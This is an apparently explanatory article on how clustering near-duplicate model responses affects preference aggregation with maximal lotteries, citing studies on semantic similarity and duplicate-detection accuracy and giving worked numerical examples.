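| Treatment | Food | Art | Romance | Near-copy | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every text counts equally | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | Art |
| Nearest-neighbour weights | 0.340 | 0.240 | 0.025 | 0.395 | Food |
| Average over thresholds from 0 to 0.5 | 0.317 | 0.317 | 0.183 | 0.183 | Food |
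| One cluster for both romance texts | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.167 | Food |

Berriaud and colleagues do not prescribe a distance, but say that platforms should choose one transparently and by agreement, because the choice determines what counts as duplication.

### Grouping responses into clusters

The method in the last row of the table treats a cluster as a single candidate. Procaccia and colleagues suggest this for data in which each text appears only once, since a cluster would have many more comparisons than any of its members. They leave open how different ways of clustering would affect robustness.

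Clustering requires a yes-or-no decision about each text, but similarity comes in degrees. A text about romantic walks by the Seine resembles one about romantic dinners by the Seine, which in turn resembles one about the best restaurants on the river. If the program merges every similar pair, the text about walks ends up in the same cluster as the one about restaurants.

Researchers already cluster model responses for other purposes, such as measuring variety or estimating how sure a model is of its answer. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, measured two ways this can go wrong, using 1,000 pairs of answers for each:

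- **Different answers look alike.** They took correct answers and changed only the key fact, so that Alfred Wallace became the author of *The Origin of Species* instead of Charles Darwin. A standard text-embedding model gave these pairs an average similarity of 0.91.
- **Equivalent answers look different.** They paired the shortest and longest correct answers to the same question. An entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another, gave them an average score of only 0.29. The long answer implies the short one, but its extra details do not follow from the short one.

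They then trained an encoder on correct and incorrect answers to the same questions, which brought these averages to 0.45 and 0.80. The developer still has to choose a similarity cutoff. In a test of how well clusters predicted wrong answers, results improved as the cutoff rose from 0.3 to 0.7. But when a full sentence and a bare name gave the same answer, they averaged a similarity of 0.57 under this encoder, so a cutoff of 0.7 would separate a typical such pair.

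Reported clustering accuracy is highest for short factual answers. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that entailment-based clustering was 94% accurate in an audit by Claude 4.5 and human reviewers. In most of the errors, the clustering separated responses that admitted ignorance in different words.

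For computer code, *Functional Entropy* (2026) checked clusters by running the programs. When a language model grouped the programs, over 93% were in clusters that matched their behaviour, whereas an entailment model put nearly all of them in one cluster. The 93% figure measures purity, which falls when programs that behave differently are merged but not when programs that behave the same are split, so putting every program in its own cluster would score 100%.

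Duplicates are harder to identify among open-ended responses. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, count two responses as different if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Their trained classifier agreed with human labels on 79% of 100 test pairs. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports 78% for a similar classifier and worse results for GPT-4o and o1-mini.

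The *NoveltyBench* procedure compares each new response with one random member of each existing cluster and puts it in the first cluster that matches. Suppose each comparison is independently right 79% of the time and the program checks the food cluster, then art, then romance. A new romance text reaches the right cluster only if all three judgments are correct, which happens 49% of the time. Errors can add up quickly this way, although topics this distinct should be easier to tell apart than the average test pair.

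### Which differences should count?

Better classifiers would not settle which responses count as duplicates. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical answers, calls the clustering of open-ended responses "inherently underdetermined" because several groupings can be valid at different levels of abstraction. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) argues that which differences matter depends on the task. Two stories with the same plot but different character names may be duplicates, but differences in names matter when a user asks for character names.

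A grouping rule that is sensible for one purpose can be wrong for learning preferences. The instructions in *MemBubble* (2026), a test of how memory affects the variety of responses, count answers as equivalent if they differ only in wording, order, detail or added caveats. But annotators may prefer one answer to another because of its detail or caveats.

*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes a case where the model correctly named Canberra as Australia's capital but often added invented details. Entailment-based clustering put these answers in separate clusters, so the researchers extracted a short answer from each response and clustered those instead. This works when only the city named matters, but in preference learning it would merge a correct response with one that contains false claims.

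### What merging adds for a maximal lottery

A maximal lottery already gives a cluster of exact clones the right total probability, but merging them makes the margins easier to estimate. If a developer spreads 2,310 comparisons evenly over all pairs of the 22 Paris texts, each pair gets only ten. Pooling the twenty romance texts gives 200 comparisons with food and reduces the maximum standard error of that margin from 0.32 to 0.07. Food and art still have only ten comparisons with each other, so the developer should also use fewer comparisons on pairs of romance texts.

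Merging also helps when different answers tie. If an answer about art appears in twenty wordings and ties with a single answer about food, the most even lottery over texts gives the food answer a probability of 1/21, while the most even lottery over clusters gives it 1/2.

Merging approximate clones stops preferences between wordings from affecting other answers, but it makes the result depend on how often the developer samples each wording. In the example with 200 annotators, the food answer beats one art text by two votes and loses to the other by two votes. Without merging, food's probability depends on which art text people prefer. If the developer pools equal numbers of comparisons for the two art texts, food and art tie. If one art text appears slightly more often than the other, either food or art wins the pooled comparison and gets all the probability.

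The developer must also decide which wording to return. Drawing one at random, in the same proportions as in the comparisons, keeps the pooled margins accurate, but always returning the same wording may make them inaccurate. Suppose one romance text beats food by 0.10 and another by 0.20, while the other margins are 0.28 as before. If the two texts are sampled equally, the pooled margin is 0.15, and the lottery gives food and romance 0.39 each and art 0.21. If the model always returns the weaker romance text, the lottery loses to food by 0.02. A second lottery within the cluster would choose the wording by preference, but it requires the within-cluster comparisons that merging was meant to avoid.

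Wrongly merging texts usually harms a maximal lottery more than wrongly separating them. Suppose a correct romance text beats food 55 to 45, while a copy with a wrong digit loses to food 40 to 60. If the developer merges the two romance texts with equal weight, their cluster wins only 47.5% of the time, and food gets all the probability. If the texts stay separate and most annotators prefer the correct one to its copy, the correct text gets all the probability. When the lottery over answers is unique, leaving two exact clones separate only requires extra comparisons. With a Borda-like method, however, putting the romance texts in two clusters would double romance's weight.

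A developer who uses a maximal lottery should therefore leave doubtful pairs separate. Text similarity can suggest which responses to merge, and comparing their margins against the same opponents can show whether annotators treat them alike. Margins alone are not enough if the developer wants to preserve variety, because people may rank answers on different topics, such as parks and romance, next to each other.
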